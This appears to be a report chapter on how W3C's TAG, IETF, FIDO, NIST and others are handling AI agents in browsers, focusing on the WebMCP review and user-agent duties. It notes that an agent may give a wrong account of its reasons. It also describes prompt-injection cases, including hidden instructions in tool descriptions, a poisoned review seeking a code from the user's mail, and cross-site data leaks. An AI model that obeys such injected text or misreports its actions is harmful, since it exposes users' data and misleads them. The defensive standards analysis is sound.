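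Even a GTIN may not identify a product precisely enough, because a manufacturer can change the product's formula or packaging. Mars and K10X presented a pilot that used GS1 Digital Link, which puts a web address in a barcode, to distinguish such variants. Paola Di Maio, from a W3C community group, pointed out that the vocabularies for describing products are still not very compatible.

Better identifiers would make a mandate for a specific filter more reliable, especially if the user let the agent choose between shops. They would also help the agent check whether a filter fits her jug. But a poor filter can have a valid GTIN, so the agent would still need to judge its quality.

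## What the W3C and other standards bodies can settle

Standards bodies can usually get agreement on shared product numbers, because shops and agents all gain from them. Limits on agents are harder to agree on, because a strict limit may protect the user but cost the shop a sale or make the browser's agent less useful. No standards body can order companies to accept such a limit.

### From a proposal to a web standard

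At the W3C, a new idea usually starts in a community group. Such a group can launch with five supporters, according to W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026). The W3C hosts these groups, but they do not necessarily represent the views of its Members or staff. WebMCP entered through an existing group, whose chair asked participants in August 2025 to vote on a new charter that included it. The charter needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass (Kostiainen, 2025).

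A community group can publish a report, and even obtain patent commitments for it, but W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) makes clear that such a report is not a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard. To get that far, a proposal normally goes through these stages:

1. Someone drafts a charter for a working group, or adds the proposal to an existing group's charter. W3C's charter template has sections for the group's scope, its deliverables and the stage each should reach.
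2. Reviewers, including the TAG, examine the draft charter before it goes to the Advisory Committee, which represents the W3C's Members. Members and the public can file formal objections.
3. The working group develops the specification. Specialists review its security, privacy, accessibility and support for different languages, and the TAG reviews its effect on the web as a whole.
4. Browser makers implement it. Groups normally aim for at least two independent implementations, which show that different teams can build the same thing from the text.

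WebMCP has not followed this order. It is still a community group draft, but its developers have already requested the specialist reviews, and Chrome lets sites try it with ordinary visitors. In June 2026, it was also proposed as a tentative deliverable of the Web Machine Learning Working Group.

A Recommendation has no legal force of its own. Browser makers choose which features to implement and how much of each to expose, as W3C's *User Agents* (2026) acknowledges. They mostly follow standards because people expect a page that works in one browser to work in the others.

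That pressure is weaker for WebMCP. If Safari never supports it, a shop can still offer tools to Chrome users while Safari users get the ordinary page. A popular browser could therefore establish WebMCP without Apple's agreement or a W3C Recommendation. The W3C has the most influence before many sites depend on the feature, because later changes could break those sites.

### The TAG's review of WebMCP

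Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member, opened the TAG's review on 11 June 2026, the day WebKit formally opposed WebMCP. He had contributed to WebKit's position. Two weeks later, Dominic Farolino of Google wrote that WebMCP's developers had not been ready to request a review.

The W3C TAG's published minutes show members disagreeing from the start. Cáceres thought WebMCP might have the largest effect on the web's architecture he had seen. Brian Kardell compared it to web services and wondered whether sites could describe their services separately, so that an agent would not have to load a page. Christian Liebel liked the proposal and thought the interface felt right to a developer. Matthew Atkinson asked whether the TAG could offer developers a smaller, safer part to experiment with. These were personal views, none of which the TAG had adopted.

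By 21 September the review had stalled. Liebel suggested reporting that there was no consensus and setting out each side's arguments. Cáceres wanted the TAG to keep looking for agreement. Hadley Beeman argued that agents would come to the web whatever the TAG decided, so it should use its influence while it could. Cáceres replied that this did not make WebMCP inevitable, because other solutions were possible.

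In October, TAG members also discussed how to label their verdict. The existing label, "satisfied with concerns", had confused people, and Cáceres recalled a working group that had noticed "satisfied" and ignored "concerns". Liebel proposed a new label for concerns that do not block the work. The wording matters because the TAG's verdict is advice, and a group that wants to go ahead can quote only the favourable part.

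Farolino wanted the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position and for TPAC, the W3C's annual meeting, held in Dublin from 26 to 30 October. Some members saw no reason to wait, but the review was not ready. On 26 October, Liebel posted an interim comment for the TAG, stating that it was not a resolution. According to the comment, WebMCP addresses real problems, since agents that operate pages can be slow and unreliable. The comment also lists concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships".

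| Concern | Whose concern it is, according to the comment | Change that the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools may offer functions that people and screen readers cannot reach, leading to a separate "web for agents" | The TAG | None |
| Sites may lose their incentive to keep pages accessible | Some members | Finish the HTML version before shipping the JavaScript one |
| Results depend on the model, the schema and the wording of descriptions | The TAG | None |
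| JavaScript tools cannot state their own language or text direction | The TAG | None |
| WebMCP would be the first web platform feature to use JSON Schema, a format from a body with which the W3C has no existing relationship | Some members | None |
| The name implies a closer link to MCP than exists | The TAG | Rename it, perhaps to "Tools" |

The TAG had not agreed on how much each point matters. The table leaves out security because the TAG plans to cover it, along with privacy and identity delegation, in a separate Finding on agentic browsing. A Finding is a document that sets out the TAG's view on a question of web architecture. Liebel added that the concerns in the planned Finding would also apply to WebMCP.

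By 24 November, the TAG had not added a resolution, a link to the Finding or an account of the Dublin discussions to its public record of the review. It is also unclear which working group, if any, will take on WebMCP. Jeffrey Yasskin told his fellow TAG members in September that Philippe Le Hégaret of the W3C's staff was trying to form one on how pages communicate with agentic browsers. The new group would still need a charter reviewed by the W3C's Members.

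### Whether WebMCP should wait for safer agents

Farolino's argument for separating WebMCP from the general security problem has four steps:

1. Agents already use websites through ordinary forms and buttons.
2. The failures that worry reviewers, such as an agent typing private details into the wrong site, happen there too.
3. No interface that browsers offer to pages can prevent those failures.
4. The solution therefore has to come from agents and browsers, and the W3C should not tie it to WebMCP. If it did and WebMCP failed, the dangers would remain.

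The evidence for the first two steps is good, since Atlas and Comet leaked private data between sites in Wang and colleagues' tests, even without WebMCP tools. But tools also create new routes for attack, such as the hidden instructions in tool descriptions that Huang described.

Idan Levin, whose company builds on WebMCP, argued in the review that tools could instead reduce the danger, because an agent that calls a tool reads less of the page. The study he cited shows that page content can mislead agents, but not that tools mislead them less often. A fair test would put the same injections into pages and into tool descriptions and results, then compare how often they worked in each. Nobody in the review cited such a test.

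The third step is true of a page's own code. The shop's page cannot detect that the text in its question box came from the user's mail. But a web specification can also set rules for the browser, as the HTML standard does for user activation, which a page cannot give itself. WebMCP's specification could similarly require the browser to ask the user before a tool places an order. At least part of the solution could therefore go into the specification under review.

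Such a rule would work best for agents built into the browser. Farolino pointed out that an outside program can control a browser through its developer tools, and that WebMCP cannot verify whether a person is in charge.

Atkinson's case for caution starts from the platform:

1. Adding WebMCP would make AI agents part of the web platform.
2. A new platform feature should improve on the present situation.
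3. The security and privacy problems have no known solution.
4. Adding WebMCP before anyone solves them would make the situation worse.

The first step overstates the W3C's control over whether agents can act on the web. Google launched auto browse in January 2026 without waiting for a standard. But if tools make agents cheaper and more reliable, more people will use agents, and shops may start to design for them.

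Lola Odelola supported the second step. When interests conflict, the W3C puts users before the people who build sites, and she did not think it should standardise an industry practice just because the practice exists. Sarah Drasner of Google agreed that users come first but wanted tools compared with what agents do now, which is to read and operate the page itself. She expects tools to be safer.

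The third step was too strong by late 2026, because origin sets, SOPGuard and planning before reading all use code to block some attacks. These defences are incomplete, and none is a standard that every agentic browser follows.

The dispute is largely about whether to count harm per task or in total. Suppose agents make a million purchases a month and one in 1,000 goes badly wrong, giving 1,000 bad purchases. If WebMCP halved that rate but tripled the number of purchases, there would be 1,500 bad purchases a month. Each purchase would be safer, as Drasner argues, but more people would be harmed, as Atkinson argues. The extra two million purchases would also have benefits, particularly for people who struggle with ordinary shop pages. These figures are invented, and neither side has offered real ones.

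In its interim comment, the TAG partly follows Farolino's division by moving the general dangers of agentic browsing to another document, but it does not accept that WebMCP can ignore them. A working group could act on both views by developing the tools and the browser's safeguards together, and by requiring the safeguards before the riskiest tools ship.

### Whether an AI agent is a user agent

Those safeguards require a browser that can act against its own agent. During the 2025 session on agentic browsing, Victor Huang proposed treating agents and user agents as separate, so that the browser could enforce fixed rules on an unpredictable model. The W3C minutes record John Wilander's observation that there used to be a user agent, and "now we have a third agent".

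The TAG's *User Agents* note of 22 October 2026 defines user agents broadly, as any software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user. Its examples include generative AI systems that "perform automated actions on the user's behalf". An agent that buys a water filter for someone clearly qualifies.

This is compatible with Huang's separation. According to the note, user agents can be components of larger applications. The browser and the agent inside it can therefore each owe duties to the same person, and the browser protects her when it stops the agent from opening her mail.

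| Duty | What the TAG expects | On the errand | Why it is hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Data revealed to sites fits the user's preferences and is kept to a minimum | The shop gets her address but nothing from her mail | A poisoned review can mislead the model |
| Honesty | The user can learn which sources the agent relied on, what it did and what happened | She learns that a customer review decided the choice of filter | The model may give a wrong account of its reasons |
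| Loyalty | Her interests come before those of the agent's maker and everyone else | The agent does not favour a shop that pays its maker | She cannot easily check what influenced the model |

The expectation about sources and actions applies when a user agent does something the user cannot readily observe, so it is especially relevant to AI agents. The TAG published its first draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), in November 2025. The August draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), did not yet include this expectation.

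Other changes made the text less prescriptive. The August requirement that a user agent "must serve its user's interests" over its maker's became a statement in October that it "serves" them. The final note also omits the August draft's requirement that a request for several permissions at once start with user activation. That requirement would not have guaranteed that a person was involved, because an agent's click can activate a page.

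The August draft allowed a user agent to collect payment if it was fair and agreed in advance. The final note drops both conditions but still requires the agent to be loyal to the user, even if she accepted the arrangement passively, as with a pre-installed default. An agent's maker could therefore take a commission from shops without breaching this duty, as long as the commission did not affect which filter the agent chose.

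If an AI agent is a user agent, its maker has a clearer standard to meet, but nobody enforces it. The TAG expects standards to turn a user agent's duties into specific requirements, and the W3C and its Members do not endorse Group Notes. The TAG also distinguishes honest mistakes from disloyalty. An agent that sent the user's mail to an attacker would have failed to protect her, even if its maker had always put her interests first.

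The note doesn't oblige sites to do anything for user agents, so Amazon could accept that Comet is one and still refuse to serve it. The duties in the note fall on the user agent, and may even give it reason to disregard a site's wishes. One participant in the 2025 session gave the example of an accessibility agent that has to ignore a page's "sensitive data" labels to complete its user's task.

The note does allow a user agent to hold its user to a promise that a site requires in return for a service. Its example is copy protection for films, where the browser stops the user from copying a film she chose to play. A shop might claim that a promise not to use an AI agent is similar. The TAG does not discuss that case, but it expects such promises not to restrict the user's other choices and to benefit her overall. A ban that mainly protected the shop's advertising would be hard to justify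 under those conditions.

### The W3C's threat models

Another participant in the 2025 session, Benjamin VanderSloot, wondered whether these proposals amounted to a user agent defending the user from her own browser. He wanted the W3C to decide on a threat model first. A threat model describes a system, what could go wrong with it and what its designers will do in response.

Simone Onofri, who leads security work at the W3C, presented an early threat model for agentic browsers in *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (2025). In his example, an agent looks up Barcelona's public holidays on a government site and enters them in his work calendar, which requires his login. The agent therefore reads untrusted content and uses his credentials in the same task.

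His model has four parts: the application, the language model, the data and the infrastructure. Attacks can enter where these parts meet the outside, through the user's input, other agents or plugins, and the web. The resulting list of threats includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, misinformation, theft of the model and attacks that make the service unavailable.

The list is useful for an AI company protecting its whole system but is less specific about the user. For example, "Leak sensitive data" covers the theft of a code from her mail but does not identify the movement between origins that made the theft possible. The list has no separate entry for an unwanted purchase. Onofri presented the model as a workshop exercise and invited others to help develop it.

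The Threat Modeling Community Group develops the threat model for agentic browsers, while the Security Interest Group works on a general Threat Model for the Web. Onofri shared a draft model for WebMCP in summer 2026, according to W3C minutes from August. In the same minutes, Farolino explained that people sometimes confuse WebMCP's dangers with others, such as an agent mixing data across tabs. A separate model for WebMCP could settle which attacks its developers must address.

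W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025) lets another group adopt the agentic browser model as a joint document. Liebel (2025) commented for the TAG that the interest group seemed well suited to discussing agent security, but that its charter should list the subject explicitly. Interest groups write reports and do not produce Recommendations. Their threat models can guide browser makers, but a working group would still have to turn the responses to those threats into requirements and tests.

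### Who works on what

The W3C covers only part of an agent's errand. Other bodies handle access tokens, sign-in, payments and the protocols that connect agents to servers.

| Body | Work on agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C, Web Machine Learning Community Group | WebMCP | Draft, with reviews unfinished and a trial in Chrome |
| W3C, TAG | Duties of user agents, and a Finding on agentic browsing | Note published on 22 October 2026, Finding announced on 26 October |
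| W3C, security groups | Threat models for the web, agentic browsers and WebMCP | Drafts |
| IETF | Delegated access tokens and signed requests | An adopted draft on identity assertions at version 04 in May 2026, several individual drafts, and a draft architecture for Web Bot Auth at the start of the year |
| OpenID Foundation | Identity and delegation | A 2025 paper on the open problems, and tests in 2026 of whether different vendors' products work together |
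| FIDO Alliance | Sign-in and payments by agents | Working groups developing AP2, which Google donated at version 0.2 |
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP | In wide use, with a major revision on 28 July 2026 |
| NIST | Guidance on agents' security and identity | An AI Agent Standards Initiative, started in February 2026 |

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP has its own working groups, and according to the project, changes to the core protocol go through a formal proposal process and its Core Maintainers. Companies can adopt a revision as soon as the project releases it, so MCP can change faster than a web standard. The W3C's slower reviews give accessibility and privacy specialists more opportunity to object.

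NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency, but its guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. Through its initiative, NIST aims to support standards that industry develops and to advance research on how to make agents secure and identifiable. It can gather evidence and suggest common practices, but it cannot require Apple to implement WebMCP in Safari or a shop to accept a particular token.

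The standards bodies' work overlaps most on identity. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's provider, OAuth tokens can name both agent and user, and FIDO is working on how agents authenticate. The three efforts can complement each other if each proves something different, but a shop may still receive three names and have to decide whether they refer to the same agent. The W3C also hosts an Agent Declaration and Assurance Community Group, listed in its June 2026 announcements.

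Five supporters are enough to start a W3C community group, so the number of groups is a measure of interest but weak evidence of what browsers will implement. In March 2026, the W3C announced groups for site policies on agents and for a browser that serves content to them. It added one on verifying agents' integrity in April and one on sharing agents' memory between systems in June. *WebAgents CG* (W3C, 2026), from an older group on web agents, describes the protocols as unclear, with "alignments, misalignments, overlaps".

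The memory group also shows how a proposal can look more official than it is. Its work depends on a protocol in the IETF's Independent Submission Stream, which publishes documents without the IETF's agreement on their content. Any report from the group would therefore have a W3C community page and a connection to the IETF's document series, but it would not be a standard of either body.

Some well-researched problems have no standard in progress. Chrome's origin sets and SOPGuard limit how an agent moves data between origins, but no working group is writing common rules for this. The proposed W3C group could do so, and might start by defining what the browser must record about the source of text and when it must ask the user before the agent writes that text elsewhere. Browser makers could then test their agents against the same cases, such as the poisoned review containing a request for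 a code from the user's mail.

No single body covers approval prompts. AP2 requires a trusted surface for payments, and OAuth services have consent screens. WebMCP's developers have not settled how to guarantee that the user sees a tool's request, and at least one of MCP's working groups leaves user experience design to each product. There is no agreed form of evidence that a person, rather than her agent, approved an ordinary action such as sharing a file.

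Standards bodies could fill both gaps if browser makers took part. The bodies can do less to settle whether a shop may refuse an agent, who pays for a bad purchase or how good a model's judgement must be. A standard can give the shop and the user a common record of what happened, but courts, legislators and the companies, through their contracts, will decide who is responsible.
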